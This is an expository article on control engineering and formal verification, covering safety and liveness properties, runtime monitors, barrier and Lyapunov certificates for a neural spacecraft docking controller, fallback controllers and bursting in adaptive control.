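# Safety and stability in control: what finite trajectories can and cannot show

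## Trajectories, specifications and what a finite run can show

Control engineering is the study of how to make a physical system behave as intended by measuring it and acting on it while it runs. Examples include thermostats, cruise control, aircraft autopilots and the software that keeps a walking robot upright. Some requirements for these systems concern what must never happen, such as a car exceeding a certain speed or a robot arm entering the space where people stand. Others concern where the system ends up, such as a room settling at the set temperature or an aircraft returning to level flight after a gust. A car breaks a speed limit at a definite moment, so a record of its speed up to that moment is enough to show the violation. Settling, however, is defined by the limit as time goes to infinity, and every record of a real system is finite.

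Engineers who approve a control system often have little more than such records. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) reports that aerospace certification commonly relies on extensive simulation and testing instead of formal verification. A learned controller is a trained rule, usually a neural network, that maps states to actions. Test runs are often the first evidence available about such a controller.

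### A cart on a rail

A cart moves on a straight rail with a mark painted at position 0. The *state* of a system is whatever one must know about it now, besides its inputs, to work out what it does next. This cart's state is its position x alone, in metres, because once a second the motor moves it a commanded distance and then stops. The *controller* is the rule that turns the state into a command. Here the rule is to move half the remaining distance toward the mark each second. The cart and controller form a *closed loop* because the position determines the command and the command changes the position. If x(k) is the position after k seconds, then x(k+1) = x(k)/2.

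A *trajectory*, or run, is the sequence of states that a system passes through from one initial state. If the cart starts at 1.6 metres, its trajectory is 1.6, 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and so on without end. A system that moves continuously traces a curve instead. A *prefix* is the finite initial part of a trajectory observed so far, such as "1.6, 0.8, 0.4" after two seconds. If a system stops, we can still treat its trajectory as infinite by repeating the last state forever.

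A *specification*, or property, is a set of allowed trajectories, and a system meets it if all its trajectories are in the set. One trajectory outside the set is therefore enough to show that the system fails. A trajectory inside the set shows only that the system met the specification on that run. For example, the cart might behave well from 1.6 metres and badly from 1.7.

"The box" is the stretch of rail from −2 to 2 metres, and "the target" is the ten centimetres on either side of the mark. Most of the argument relies on three specifications: always stay in the box, reach the target, and reach the target within 10 steps.

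### Safety and liveness

The vocabulary for sorting such specifications comes from computer science. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, distinguished safety properties, which state that "something will not happen", from liveness properties, which state that "something must happen". Two older notions applied to programs that run once and end. Partial correctness means that if the program stops, its answer is right, and termination means that it does stop. Few programs made of several simultaneous processes are supposed to stop, so, as Lamport later recalled, he had to generalise both notions.

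Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the definitions now in general use. A property P is a *safety property* if every trajectory outside P has a *bad prefix*, meaning a prefix that no continuation can bring back into P. "Always stay in the box" is a safety property. If the cart stands at 2.3 metres after seven seconds, the first eight positions form a bad prefix, whatever the cart does afterwards. The definition requires only that the violation be permanent and happen at an identifiable point.

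A property P is a *liveness property* if every finite prefix has some continuation that lies in P. "Reach the target" qualifies, since a cart that has strayed a kilometre down the rail may still come back. "Every finite prefix" means every finite sequence of positions, including those the cart could never produce. The required good thing need not occur at a single moment. Alpern and Schneider's example is starvation freedom, which requires a process to make progress infinitely often. For the cart, the counterpart is to return to the target infinitely often.

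Adding a deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. "Reach the target within 10 steps" is a safety property even though it requires something to happen, because ten steps spent outside the target make a bad prefix. Alpern and Schneider remark that a safety property can never require something to happen "sometime", which under their formal definition has to mean with no time limit.

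Lamport distinguished safety from liveness because proving them takes different techniques. One of his examples is a buffer with room for b messages, which one process fills while another empties it. To show that the number of messages always stays between 0 and b, he shows that a suitable set of assertions holds at the start and that no single step of either process can make them false. This kind of proof, called an invariance argument, also works for the cart, because if x lies between −2 and 2, so does x/2. Proving liveness takes what Alpern and Schneider call a well-foundedness argument, in which some quantity falls at every step and cannot fall forever. For a cart at 1.6 metres, that quantity can be the number of halvings left before the target, which runs 4, 3, 2, 1, 0. Both arguments work by checking a condition state by state, so neither requires following a trajectory to its end.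 Control engineers do the same for continuous motion with barrier functions and Lyapunov functions.

### Splitting a specification in two

Many specifications are neither safety nor liveness properties. One example is "stay in the box until you reach the target, and do reach it". A cart that leaves the box in its third second, before reaching the target, has produced a bad prefix, so the specification is not a liveness property. A cart that stays at 1 metre forever without reaching the target also violates the specification but never produces a bad prefix, so the specification is not a safety property either. In the lecture slides *Formal Specification*, Tripakis (2019) splits specifications of this form into a safety part (here, do not leave the box before reaching the target) and a liveness part (reach the target).

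Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof treats the set of all infinite sequences of states as a topological space, in which two trajectories are close if they share a long prefix. Each basic open set consists of all trajectories that begin with a given prefix. A set is open if it is a union of basic open sets, closed if its complement is open, and dense if it shares at least one trajectory with every nonempty open set.

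In this space the safety properties are exactly the closed sets. A trajectory that violates a safety property has a bad prefix, and every trajectory with that prefix also violates the property, so the property's complement is open. The liveness properties are exactly the dense sets, because every prefix has a continuation in P if and only if P meets every basic open set.

Take any property P. Let S be its closure, the set of trajectories whose every prefix has some continuation in P. S is the smallest safety property that contains P. Let L consist of P together with everything outside S. The intersection of S and L is P, because P lies inside S and the rest of L lies outside it. To show that L is dense, take any prefix. If some continuation of it lies in P, that continuation is in L. If none does, every trajectory that begins with this prefix lies outside S and is therefore in L. Pasqua and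 Mastroeni, in *On topologies for (hyper)properties*, give essentially this construction for an arbitrary topological space.

For the cart that must stay in the box until it reaches the target, the recipe yields the same safety part as Tripakis's but a weaker liveness part, which requires the cart to reach the target or leave the box at some point. The split is therefore not unique. Alpern and Schneider also show that, if a system has two different states a and b, every property P is the intersection of two *liveness* properties. One is P together with all trajectories that eventually stay in state a forever, and the other is P together with all those that eventually stay in state b forever. The existence of a decomposition is therefore a weak result on its own. The first theorem is useful to someone watching a run because the set S has the same bad prefixes as P, and so captures everything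 about P that a finite observation could show to be violated.

### Refuting and confirming

A bad prefix proves that a run violates a specification. A prefix can also prove that a run satisfies a specification, if every continuation of the prefix satisfies it. A specification is *refutable* if every run that violates it has a finite prefix that proves the violation, and *confirmable* if every run that satisfies it has a finite prefix that proves it does. Refutable specifications are also called safety properties, and confirmable ones are called co-safety properties. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) presents the two classes as duals.

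| Specification for the cart | Refutable (safety) | Confirmable | Liveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay in the box | yes | no | no |
| Reach the target | no | yes | yes |
| Reach the target within 10 steps | yes | yes | no |
| Stay in the box until reaching the target | no | yes | no |
| Return to the target again and again | no | no | yes |
| Enter the target at some time and never leave it again | no | no | yes |
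| Converge to the mark | no | no | yes |

A finite run can refute "always stay in the box" but cannot confirm it, because even after a thousand seconds inside the box, the cart may leave in the next second. "Reach the target" is confirmed when the cart arrives, but a finite run cannot refute it, because the cart may still arrive later. With the deadline, the run either confirms or refutes it by step 10 at the latest.

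A liveness property need not be confirmable. "Reach the target" is both, but returning to the target again and again is a liveness property that no prefix confirms. In the table, a "no" for refutability means that some runs violate the property without any prefix showing the violation. For example, "stay in the box until reaching the target" is not refutable because a run can stay in the box forever without reaching the target, although runs that leave the box first do refute it.

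Convergence is the hardest property to judge from a finite run, because any prefix can continue in a way that converges or in a way that doesn't. After 1.6, 0.8, 0.4, for example, the halving could go on forever, or the cart could stick at 0.4. Unless we know something more about the cart, the prefix gives no evidence about whether it converges.

Convergence is one half of *asymptotic stability*, the usual requirement for a controller that should hold a set point. Asymptotic stability means that trajectories stay as close to the set point as desired if they start close enough to it, and that trajectories starting near it converge to it as time goes to infinity. The requirement to stay close compares trajectories from many starting points, so observing a single trajectory could not settle it, even over infinite time. Sogokon and colleagues describe hyperproperties, a class of statements that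 take more than one trajectory to check, and point to work that expresses stability requirements in this form.

### Monitors and what they assume

A *monitor* is a procedure that reads the growing prefix of a run and issues verdicts. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime verification for LTL and TLTL*, use three truth values for a partial observation, which amount to the verdicts *violated* if no possible continuation satisfies the specification, *satisfied* if all of them do, and *undecided* otherwise. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, proves that no later observation changes a verdict of "violated" or "satisfied". "Undecided" may be permanent too. Bollig calls a prefix *ugly* if every extension of it remains undecided, and every prefix is ugly for the last three rows of the table.

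*Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021) claims that a monitor for a safety property can report only negative or inconclusive verdicts. This is true of "always stay in the box" but not of all safety properties. "Reach the target within 10 steps" is also a safety property, and if a cart arrives at step 4, the monitor can report that the property is satisfied. For the same reason, Bollig classes "p holds at the next step" as both a safety and a co-safety property.

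Monitoring can be worthwhile even for specifications that are neither refutable nor confirmable. A specification passes Bollig's test if every prefix has some finite continuation that leads to a definite verdict. "Reach the target or stay in the box forever" passes because the cart could always still reach the target, which would satisfy the specification. "Return to the target again and again" fails because no finite run can satisfy or violate it conclusively.

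All these verdicts depend on which continuations count as possible. Classical monitoring, as Bollig describes it, treats the system as a complete black box, so every sequence of states counts as a possible continuation. For the cart, this includes a jump of forty metres in one second. Someone who knows more about the system can rule out such continuations, and each one ruled out may turn an "undecided" into a definite verdict.

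Suppose an observer does not know the controller but knows that the motor never moves the cart more than half a metre per step. The cart must reach the target within ten steps, but after seven it is still at its starting position of 1.9 metres. Three more steps can bring it only to 0.4 metres, still short of the target, so the monitor can report "violated" at step 7. Without the limit on movement, it could not do so until step 10. Now suppose the observer knows the full law x(k+1) = x(k)/2. Then the single observation x(0) = 1.6 confirms both that the cart always stays in the box and that it converges. No further observations are needed, but the law itself must be justified.

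Bollig gives a small example in which an assumption makes "no error ever occurs" confirmable. The system runs normally for a while, then exactly one of two events occurs, an error or a harmless event r, and after that it runs normally forever. A monitor that uses this assumption can report "satisfied" as soon as r occurs. Without the assumption, it would stay undecided for as long as no error occurred. *Monitorability under assumptions* (Henzinger and Saraç, 2020) treats assumptions in general, as restrictions on the traces that a monitor may encounter. An assumption may come from knowledge of the system, its environment or another monitor connected to it. The paper also constructs cases in which an assumption makes a non-monitorable property monitorable.

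The verdict is only as reliable as the assumption behind it. An observed prefix can contradict an assumption, as *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) points out, and then someone has to revise it. The halving cart contradicts the half-metre assumption in its first second, when it moves 0.8 metres. But "never more than half a metre per step" is itself a safety property, so a finite run can refute it but cannot confirm it. Support for it has to come from somewhere else, such as the physics of the motor or a proof.

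### Two meanings of "safety"

Outside computer science, "safety" usually means avoiding harm. Sogokon and colleagues warn that safety specifications in industrial practice do not always match the computer science definition. Besides bounds that must hold at all times, safety-critical requirements can include eventually reaching some set of states, various kinds of stability, strict deadlines and the absence of oscillations. A strict deadline is a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, but convergence and eventual arrival without a deadline are not, even if a system could do damage by failing to converge.

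One of their examples is an oil drill whose bit can repeatedly stick and come loose, which damages the drill pipes. They require the angular velocity to enter a steady range well away from zero within T time units and remain there. The velocity must therefore be in that range at every moment from T onward, so a single lapse after T refutes the requirement. Without the deadline T, the velocity would only have to enter the range eventually and stay there, and a drill could keep sticking and damaging its pipes for years without producing a bad prefix.

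Engineers often include such time limits. Sogokon and colleagues quote hypothetical requirements for turning a spacecraft to a commanded direction, in which the 5% settling time must be at most 5 minutes and the 2% settling time at most 7 minutes. The settling time is the time after which the error stays within the stated percentage, so a finite record can refute both requirements. Neither requirement implies convergence, since a spacecraft that wavers forever with an error of 1% satisfies both.

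## A spacecraft docking controller: speed limit and arrival

Docking one spacecraft with another involves both a safety property and a liveness property. In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) set out to prove both for a neural network that steers a *deputy* spacecraft toward a *chief* spacecraft, with both moving in one plane. They trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions in simulation and adjusts the network to earn more reward.

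The state consists of four numbers: the deputy's position (x, y) in metres and its velocity (vx, vy) in metres per second. The coordinate frame turns with the orbit and keeps the chief at (0, 0). At each time step the network reads the state and chooses two thrust forces, Fx and Fy, each between −1 and 1 newton. The motion follows the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations, a linear approximation of how one orbiting body moves as seen from another:

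- rate of change of vx = 2n·vy + 3n²·x + Fx/m
- rate of change of vy = −2n·vx + Fy/m

Here m is the deputy's mass, 12 kilograms, and n is the orbital rate, 0.001027 radians per second, or one orbit in about 102 minutes. Near the chief, thrust affects the deputy's motion far more than the orbital terms do. Full thrust along one axis accelerates the deputy at 0.083 metres per second squared, while the orbital terms contribute less than 0.001 within ten metres of the chief and at permitted speeds.

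The safety requirement is that the deputy's speed never exceeds 0.2 metres per second plus 2n times its distance from the chief. This limit tightens as the deputy approaches, from 0.51 metres per second at 150 metres to 0.22 at ten metres. The liveness requirement is that the deputy eventually reaches the dock. For the proofs, the dock is a square around the chief with sides of 0.7 metres.

### What one run settles

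If the deputy exceeds the speed limit at step 12, the trajectory up to that step proves the violation. Arrival is likewise proved by the trajectory up to docking. If the limit applies only until docking, a run that docks without exceeding it shows that both requirements are met, but only for that starting state.

A run that stops before docking does not settle whether the deputy would eventually arrive, however bad the run looks. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, a companion paper by Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024), shows a run in which the deputy, controlled by an earlier, larger network, starts about 0.7 metres from the chief, moves steadily away, and turns back only after many steps.

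When docking has a deadline, a run that ends without docking can count as a failure. Mandal and colleagues simulated networks of several sizes for at most 2,000 steps per run. Their smallest network, with two layers of four neurons, docked in only 10% of 4,000 runs. The other 90% show that this network doesn't always dock within 2,000 steps, but they leave open whether it would always dock eventually.

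The deadline and the speed limit together can make a violation inevitable before the deadline passes. Suppose the deputy must dock within 60 seconds without speeding, and needs at least 45 seconds to cover the last ten metres within the speed limit. If it is still ten metres out with 40 seconds left, it must either miss the deadline or break the limit. A monitor that accounts for how position depends on velocity can therefore report "violated" at that point.

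### From many runs to all runs

In the same simulations, a network with two layers of 64 neurons docked and kept the speed limit in 100% of runs. Even if that figure is exact and not rounded, the usual statistical bound shows only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,300, with 95% confidence, for starting states drawn in the same way. The starting region contains infinitely many states, and failures may be concentrated in a part that random sampling rarely hits. For tasks without a natural end, such as holding a position beside the chief, the simulations also can't rule out later failures, because each run covers only finitely many steps.

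*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) describes a car controller that had no unsafe runs in 1,000, but a formal analysis found a possible violation at the third step. The analysis covers somewhat more states than the car can reach, so the violation may be an artefact of the method or a rare event that the sampling missed, and the 1,000 runs do not show which.

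### Induction on an invariant set

To cover all starting states and all times, a proof has to replace runs with a condition on single steps. The simplest illustration is a vehicle rolling toward a wall. Its state is its distance d from the wall in metres and its speed v, a whole number of metres per second. Once a second, the controller chooses one of two commands:

- coast: d becomes d − v, and v stays the same
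- brake at 1 metre per second squared: d becomes d − v + ½, and v becomes v − 1

A vehicle at rest stays where it is. The safety requirement is that d never falls below 0.

The condition that d is at least 0 is not enough for a proof by induction, because it can hold now and fail a second later. At 2 metres and 4 metres per second, the vehicle has not yet hit anything, but even with the brakes on, d will be −1.5 a second later. The proof must use a smaller set of states that excludes those from which a crash is already unavoidable.

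An *invariant set* is a set of states that the system cannot leave once inside. If an invariant set contains every starting state and no unsafe state, the system is safe by induction, because every trajectory starts in the set and no step leaves it. Lamport's buffer proof uses the same kind of induction.

In every safe system, all the states reachable from the starting states form such a set. In practice, it is hard to find one with a description simple enough to check.

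The set of states that satisfy the docking speed limit is a natural candidate for an invariant set. As the deputy approaches at 0.22 metres per second, the limit falls by less than 0.0005 metres per second each second, and the thrusters can slow the deputy far faster than that. But a trained network may not use the thrusters properly. One network with two layers of 32 neurons kept the deputy within the limit in only 5% of its simulated runs.

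Mandal and colleagues check the induction step by searching for a counterexample, which is a state that obeys the speed limit but whose successor breaks it. They use Marabou, a program that checks statements about a neural network for all inputs in a region. Because Marabou needs piecewise linear conditions, they replace the square roots in the speed limit with conservative linear bounds. If the search finds no counterexample, the induction step holds, but any counterexample it does find may be due to the approximation.

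### Barrier functions

A *barrier function* B describes an invariant set by a number attached to each state. It must meet three conditions:

1. B is at most 0 at every starting state.
2. B is greater than 0 at every unsafe state.
3. If B is at most 0 at a state, it is also at most 0 at the next state.

The states with B ≤ 0 then form an invariant set that contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones, so the induction argument applies. In continuous time, one version of condition 3 requires B to be decreasing wherever it equals 0. To become positive, B would have to rise through 0, which it cannot do if it is decreasing there.

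For the vehicle, take B = v²/2 − d, the braking distance minus the distance left. If d is below 0, B is positive, so condition 2 holds. Condition 1 holds for any starting region in which the vehicle still has room to stop. Braking leaves B unchanged, because (v − 1)²/2 − (d − v + ½) = v²/2 − d. Coasting raises B by v. Condition 3 therefore holds for a controller that coasts only when B + v ≤ 0 and otherwise brakes. From 20 metres at 4 metres per second, it produces this run:

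| Second | Distance d | Speed v | B | Next command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 4 | −12 | coast |
| 1 | 16 | 4 | −8 | coast |
| 2 | 12 | 4 | −4 | coast |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 0 | brake |
| 4 | 4.5 | 3 | 0 | brake |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | brake |
| 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | brake |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

The algebra proves the result for every state with B ≤ 0, and the run only illustrates it. The proof depends on the brakes delivering the assumed deceleration. If they delivered only half of it, stopping from 4 metres per second would take 16 metres, and the vehicle would hit the wall.

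### What Mandal and colleagues proved

A barrier function does not show that the deputy ever docks, so Mandal and colleagues use a certificate V that must also decrease. This idea comes from Lyapunov functions, which a later section builds for a pendulum. V must be at most β at every starting state and at least α at every unsafe state, with α > β. Whenever the deputy is outside the dock and V ≤ β, V must fall by at least ε in the next step.

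Until the deputy docks, V stays at or below β, so the deputy never enters an unsafe state. If V also has a lowest value ψ, it cannot keep falling by ε forever, so the deputy must dock within (β − ψ)/ε steps.

The certificate thus proves that the deputy will dock by a definite deadline, but the deadline can be very loose. The paper uses β = 1 and ε = one ten-millionth, and its most successful variant fixes V at −10 inside the dock. With these values, the formula gives a deadline of at least 110 million steps, or more than three years at one step per second. Most of the simulated networks docked in 50 to 60 steps on average. The proof rules out a deputy that never docks, but it would not help a mission planner who needs docking within minutes.

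V is a neural network, which the authors trained together with the controller. They used Marabou to search for states that broke the conditions, added nearby states to the training data, and trained again until Marabou found none. They made five attempts per setting, allowing 12 hours for each. The deputy started at rest in a square around the chief.

| Certificate | Starting square | Successful attempts | Mean time when successful |
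|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | ±1 m | 1 of 5 | 3.0 hours |
| Plain | ±2 to ±5 m | none | – |
| Values fixed in the dock and at unsafe states | ±2 m | 5 of 5 | 1.9 hours |
| Values fixed in the dock and at unsafe states | ±3 m | 2 of 5 | 1.8 hours |
| Values fixed in the dock and at unsafe states | ±4 and ±5 m | none | – |
| Chain of five certificates | ±11 m | 5 of 5 | 7.7 hours |

The first controller in the chain handles the area near the dock. Each later controller starts from a larger square and only has to bring the deputy to a state that the previous certificate covers. The fastest proof for the ±11 m square took 5.7 hours, but the chain's times include only the fastest attempt at each earlier stage, so the total computing effort was larger.

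The verified problem is also an easier version of the original benchmark, which used networks with 256 neurons per layer and starting distances of up to 150 metres. The verified controllers have two layers of 20 neurons. The proof covers only the states at successive time steps in the Clohessy–Wiltshire model, so it does not rule out brief speeding between steps.

Other methods proved less. In the companion paper, Mandal and colleagues tried *k-induction*, which looks k steps ahead instead of one. They divided a region of ±25 metres into 71 parts and proved for each that, after at most 12 steps, either the deputy's distance from the chief or its speed has fallen. The abstract presents this as verifying liveness, but the paper notes that it does not prove docking, which would also require showing that a deputy moving closer keeps getting closer. They also divided the state space into cells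 and recorded which cells the deputy could reach from which. The resulting graph contained cycles and paths out of the region that may not match any real trajectory, so it could not be used to prove or rule out arrival.

### Later work on docking

*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025), an account of the research programme behind the docking proofs, calls them state of the art but says they also show the limits of current methods, which handle only systems with small observation and action spaces and relatively simple dynamics. *Closing the Loop* (2026) still includes a docking controller of the original size, with two layers of 256 neurons, among its benchmarks. That benchmark runs for 40 steps, so a proof over that period would not cover later steps.

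Kresse and colleagues report that no entrant in a 2025 verification competition certified the docking benchmark for its full starting region, even over 40 steps. They certified three of their own controllers from a larger starting region all the way to docking. Their controllers divide the state space into finitely many cells and use one fixed action in each, which makes it easier to compute a set containing every state the deputy can reach. They tracked these sets for more than 850 steps, until all of them lay in the dock.

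When a set touches an unsafe state, the method searches the earlier steps for one at which a different action would have avoided it. It then changes the action only in the cells concerned. One docking controller needed no changes, another needed changes in 5 cells, and a third needed changes in 3,309 cells, less than a thousandth of a percent of the total. Verification and repair took between 15 minutes and just over an hour per controller.

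*Proof-Carrying Evolution* (Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues, 2026) treats the docking deadline as the quantity to improve. Its controllers are simple linear formulas, not neural networks. A language model or a classical search procedure proposes the numbers in both the formula and its certificate, and an exact check accepts or rejects the pair. Pairs with better certified docking times rank higher.

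One experiment compared searches with and without a rule that kept certified candidates. Every run with the rule found new certified designs, and no run without it did. When the 9,399 controllers from the search without the rule were checked after the design was finished, certificates were found for only 2.

### Late alarms and fallback controllers

If there is no proof for the learned controller, we can monitor it during operation, but a plain safety monitor reports a violation only after it happens. Suppose the vehicle starts 20 metres from the wall at 4 metres per second and its controller never brakes. From second 0 to second 6, its distances in metres are 20, 16, 12, 8, 4, 0 and −4. A monitor for "d never falls below 0" reports "violated" at second 6, but the last chance to brake was at second 3.

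Accounting for the dynamics improves a monitor's verdict, but the verdict still comes too late to prevent a crash. A monitor that accounts for the strength of the brakes can report "violated" at second 4, the earliest moment at which a crash is certain. To be useful, an alarm has to come while the specification can still be met, which means before the system leaves the invariant set.

Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019), in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, therefore pair the main controller with a backup controller. The backup may perform worse, but it is known to keep the system safe forever if it starts within a certain region. For the vehicle, the backup controller applies the brakes, and the region is the set of states with B ≤ 0.

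The simplest switching rule computes the state that the main controller's next command would lead to. If that state is in the region, the vehicle executes the command; otherwise, the backup takes over. Under this rule, the vehicle brakes at second 3 regardless of the main controller's command. The safety proof uses only the dynamics, the region and the backup, so the main controller can be an unverified neural network.

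Abate and colleagues also let the main controller leave the region if it can provide a sequence of commands that leads back. Suppose the backup is certified only for speeds up to 2 metres per second. At a distance of 8 metres and a speed of 4 metres per second, the main controller can propose two braking commands that would bring the vehicle to 2 metres and 2 metres per second, inside the region. The system applies the first command and stores the second. If the main controller produces no valid plan a second later, the system applies the stored command and hands over to the backup. This method requires the system to simulate several steps ahead at every step.

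*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design of this kind, in which a verified safe controller takes over when a monitor detects unsafe behaviour or a broken constraint. For the vehicle, the monitor would have to check that B ≤ 0 will hold after the next command, because the safe controller would take over too late if the monitor waited for d to fall below 0.

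A fallback controller can obey the speed limit forever without docking, for example by bringing the deputy to rest five metres from the chief and holding it there. Abate and colleagues restrict their method to safety properties because guaranteeing a liveness property, such as arrival, seems to them essentially the same as designing a correct controller from the start.

A deadline makes arrival a safety property, but the backup must then be able to dock, and its region must depend on the time left. A backup that approaches at 0.15 metres per second needs at least 31 seconds to reach the dock from five metres straight out along one axis. If the deadline is 60 seconds, the backup must take over from there by second 29.

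## An adaptive controller that tracks well and then bursts

One run can prove that the deputy arrived, because docking ends at a definite moment. An autopilot, however, must hold a heading indefinitely, and its error is usually required to converge to zero. This means that for every band around zero, however narrow, there is a time after which the error stays inside the band. In symbols, if x(t) is the error at step t, then for every ε > 0 there is a T such that |x(t)| ≤ ε for all t ≥ T.

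No prefix can determine whether a run converges, as the halving cart illustrated. The proof is that any prefix x(0), …, x(n) can continue in either of two ways. If the error is 0 at every later step, the run converges, because T = n + 1 works for every band. If the error is 1 at every later step, the run never settles in the band from −½ to ½, so it does not converge. A limit on how far the system can move in one step let the cart's monitor report a missed deadline early, but it does not help here, because the error can approach 0 or 1 in as many small steps as the limit requires and then stay there.

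### A growing part too small to see

These continuations may look contrived, since real systems rarely switch from one behaviour to another for no reason. But the difficulty remains when a single law governs the whole run. Suppose the error is the sum of a shrinking part and a growing part:

x(t) = 0.9^t + 10^−9 · 1.01^t

At first the shrinking part is a billion times larger than the growing part. The total falls until step 200, where it is about 0.000000008, and then rises by about 1% per step. After 1,000 steps the growing part is only about 0.00002. It passes 1 at step 2,083 and 60 before step 2,500.

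A sensor that rounds to three decimals reads 0.000 from step 73 to step 1,318. An engineer who ends the test at step 1,000 has seen more than 900 consecutive zeros, just as if the growing part were absent. A longer test would expose this system, but each tenfold reduction in the growing part's initial size delays its appearance by about 231 steps, and nothing limits how small it can start. For any test length and any sensor resolution, some system of this form passes the test and diverges later. With exact readings, an observer who also knew the form of the law could detect the growing part, as a later section discusses.

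### How the gains drift

Adaptive control can produce runs of this kind. While it operates, an adaptive controller adjusts its own gains, the numbers that set how strongly it responds to each signal. Engineers use one when they do not know the *plant* (the system being controlled) well enough to fix the gains in advance. In one common design, the controller compares the plant's output with that of a reference model, a simulated system that responds the way the designers want the plant to respond, and changes the gains to reduce the difference.

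Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, simulated such a controller on a simple plant. The controller is designed for a plant whose output y settles at twice the input u with a time constant of one second. The simulated plant does this, but it also has faster, well-damped dynamics that the design leaves out. The controller applies u = k_r·r + k_y·y, where r is the command, and starts with k_r = 1.14 and k_y = −0.65.

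In one simulation the command is constant at 2, and a disturbance of 0.5·sin 8t enters the measured output. The trouble then develops in four steps:

1. Many pairs of gains hold the output at the command. Because y settles at 2u, it equals r whenever k_r = 0.5 − k_y. The pairs (1.15, −0.65) and (10.5, −10) both satisfy this, and the settled output does not reveal which pair is in use.
2. The controller cannot remove the disturbance completely. An oscillation of some amplitude a remains in the measured output, and the same oscillation appears in the error.
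3. The adjustment law changes k_y at a rate equal to minus the measured output times the error. The oscillation multiplied by itself is never negative and averages a²/2, so its effect accumulates instead of cancelling over each cycle. A slight offset in the average output meanwhile pushes k_r up. Averaged over a cycle, k_y falls by about a²/4 per second and k_r rises by the same amount, which keeps the pair close to the line k_r = 0.5 − k_y.
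4. The stronger feedback eventually destabilises the dynamics that the design ignored. At 16.1 radians per second, the plant's output lags its input by half a cycle, so a correction at that frequency reinforces the oscillation it should oppose. With fixed gains, the loop is stable only while k_y stays above about −17. Beyond that, the oscillation grows with every cycle.

When a is near 0.5, the gain drifts at about 0.06 per second, and the drift slows as the feedback strengthens and suppresses more of the disturbance. The gain therefore takes several minutes to reach −17. During that time, the output appears to have settled into a steady oscillation around the command.

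Rohrs and colleagues report several simulations of this plant. They do not state when each instability began, so the times below are the lengths of their plots.

| Command | Disturbance | Length of plot | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | 20 s | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | 20 s | no instability observed |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | 72 s | unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | 560 s | seems settled, then unstable |
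| 0 | constant 3 | 1,120 s | settles with a constant error for a long time, then unstable |

In the 560-second plot, the disturbance goes through about 700 cycles. The quiet period can last much longer, because the drift is proportional to a² (step 3), so the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output. Reducing that disturbance to a tenth would extend the quiet period from nine minutes to fifteen hours. Filtering therefore makes the output look better and the eventual failure harder to find by testing. In these simulations with a constant command, the drift occurred however small the disturbance was.

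Likewise, the twenty seconds without instability in the second row of the table cannot show that the system will remain stable. Rohrs and colleagues say only that the algorithm "may stabilize" with such a command.

Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) describe the instability of slow adaptation as a new phenomenon that does not occur in feedback systems with fixed parameters. A long run without a burst is therefore even weaker evidence of stability for a controller that keeps adjusting itself than for one with fixed gains, because its gains at the end of the test may differ from those that performed well at the beginning.

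### Bursts that come back

An adaptive system can also recover and then fail again. Brian Anderson's *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985) showed that with several widely used algorithms, a system's variables can burst and then die down. A burst makes the signals vary enough to distinguish good gains from bad ones, so the adjustment law can correct the gains. Once the output is quiet again, the signals vary too little to do this, and the gains can resume drifting.

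Engineers call signals *persistently exciting* if they keep varying enough to determine the unknown parameters. Espana and Praly (1993) summarise Anderson's view that bursting under random disturbances results from command signals that are not persistently exciting. One example is a constant command, which a controller normally receives when it holds a set point.

Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, proved that bursting is not specific to one adjustment law. The proof covers any algorithm that estimates an unknown parameter θ from a known signal w and a measurement y = wθ + d, where d is a small disturbance. The only substantial assumption is that the algorithm finds θ when the data are exact and w is persistently exciting.

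Suppose the true θ is 1, the algorithm is told only that θ lies between 0 and 10, and the disturbance d never exceeds 0.01 in magnitude. Let w be 0.001 and d be 0.009. The measurement θw + d is then 0.001 + 0.009 = 0.01, exactly what θ = 10 would produce without a disturbance. The algorithm converges to 10, and its prediction error goes to zero. Now let w jump to 1 and d change to −0.01. The algorithm predicts 10, but the measurement is 0.99, so the error is 9.01. Repeating the two phases produces bursts forever.

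Halving the disturbance would hardly change the burst, because w can also be halved during the quiet phase. Tsakalis shows that the worst-case burst size depends on the range of possible parameters and the size of the signal, and does not go to zero as the disturbance does. The worst case assumes that someone chooses both w and d to mislead the algorithm, so the result does not show how often bursts occur in practice.

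A partial remedy is a dead zone, which stops adjustment when the error is below a threshold, so that small disturbances cannot move the gains. This fails if the plant changes. While w is zero, y is zero whatever θ is, so θ can move slowly from one end of its range to the other without producing any error until w is nonzero again. Tsakalis calls the estimator "blind" to this drift.

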